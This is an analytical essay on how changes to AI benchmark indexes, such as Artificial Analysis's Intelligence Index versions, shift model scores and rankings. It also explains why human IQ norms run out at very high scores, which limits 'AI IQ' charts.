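In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI prices were falling after adjusting for model quality. The estimate was 0.73 log points a year, meaning that the price of a given quality roughly halved each year. When Zhu left out the benchmarks with signs of contamination, the models' ranking hardly changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.998), but the estimated price trend changed by 0.49 log points a year, about two thirds of its original size. A claim such as "60 points in 30 months" is vulnerable to the same problem because it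 depends on the distances between scores.

### One model, three scores in eight weeks

Artificial Analysis faced this choice with its Intelligence Index, which, like Shea's composite, is a weighted average of benchmark results. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable while companies released major new models, but that progress had since become too fast to wait any longer. It removed GPQA Diamond because it was saturated and added two tests of office work with long documents. A few days later, it replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0 and a banking test with a broader one on business software.

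The scores for version 4.1.1 come from OpenAI's September table, and those for version 4.3 from Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −12.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −13.9 |

All five scores fell, which doesn't mean the models became worse. The uneven size of the drops matters more. GPT-6 Astra rose from fourth of these five to a tie for first. Its lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from 0.3 points to about six, a gain that Artificial Analysis (2026) highlighted in its 9 September article on the model. The old index would have given a buyer almost no reason to pay for the upgrade.

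The new Terminal-Bench accounts for nearly two of those six points, because it makes up 10% of the index and GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor on it by 19.2 percentage points. In OpenAI's results, the two models were only 1.4 percentage points apart on GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis had just removed from the index.

On 27 October, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 points on version 5. Its scores within eight weeks were therefore 61, 53 and 57. A chart joining them would show a decline and partial recovery that didn't happen.

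Kimi K3.1 Pro also fell from fourth place to ninth in version 5, as Pearl reported, and its distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new version relies more on private questions, so training on public ones may have raised the old score. But Pearl also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who said that Chinese developers had not made mathematics and science a priority. The drop can't show which explanation is right, because Artificial Analysis changed the subjects and the share of private questions at the same time.

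Artificial Analysis can at least put the current models on each new version, because it runs the tests itself. Shea relies on results that others publish, and few people have a reason to run GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark from 2026. Running the models himself would be expensive on some tests. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000 for each setting. At $20,000 each, testing 50 models would cost $1 million, though small models would cost much less. Companies also withdraw old models, after which outsiders can't test them.

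Artificial Analysis now publishes a second number, the Progress Index, for comparisons over time. *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate based on item response theory, a group of statistical methods from exam design that estimate question difficulty and test-taker ability together. The ECI from Epoch AI similarly links old and new tests through models that have taken both, and it has no fixed maximum. Linking tests this way is better than joining the scores from successive versions of an average, but it still needs models with informative results on both tests. When every model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, the results provided very little information for such a method.

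Shea could adopt this approach and keep his charts consistent from one version to the next. He would then have to decide where the stronger models belong on a human scale, and people can help with that only to a limited extent.

### Where the scale runs out of people

Publishers of human IQ tests also replace old questions, but each new edition has a new norm sample, whose average score is again set to 100. They can give the old and new editions to the same people to see how the scores compare. This works well near the middle of the scale, where there are many people, but not far above it, where there are too few.

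The table shows how many people with very high IQs a norm sample of 2,000 would include, assuming that scores follow the normal curve all the way up:

| IQ | People at or above | Expected number in a sample of 2,000 | Sample needed to include 100 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 1 in 741 | 2.7 | 74,000 |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.06 | 3.2 million |
| 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.0006 | 350 million |
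| 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000002 | 100 billion |

Two or three people are too few to fix the meaning of 145 precisely, and a sample of this size will usually contain nobody at 160. Finding 100 people at 190 would require more than ten times the world's population. Nobody can check whether real ability follows the normal curve that far out, so the rarities in the lower rows come from the formula, not from observation.

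AI IQ scores could soon reach this part of the scale. If the best score kept rising from 136 by 24 points a year, the rate on Shea's launch chart, it would pass 160 in May 2027 and 190 in the summer of 2028. That rate depends on his curves, but a slower one would only delay these scores. He could prevent them by leaving the ceilings low, but then the models' scores would cluster below the ceilings.

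ARC-AGI-3 has already reached a version of this limit. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. At maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But a model gets no extra credit for beating the baseline, so a successor that used half as many actions as Astra would score no higher on those levels.

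The action counts could still rank the two models, since a test can separate them well beyond human level, but they would not provide an IQ for either. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level, and it gives only one typical result, but a norm table needs the full range of human results. Even with the full range, the models could be compared with people only up to the most efficient person in the sample.
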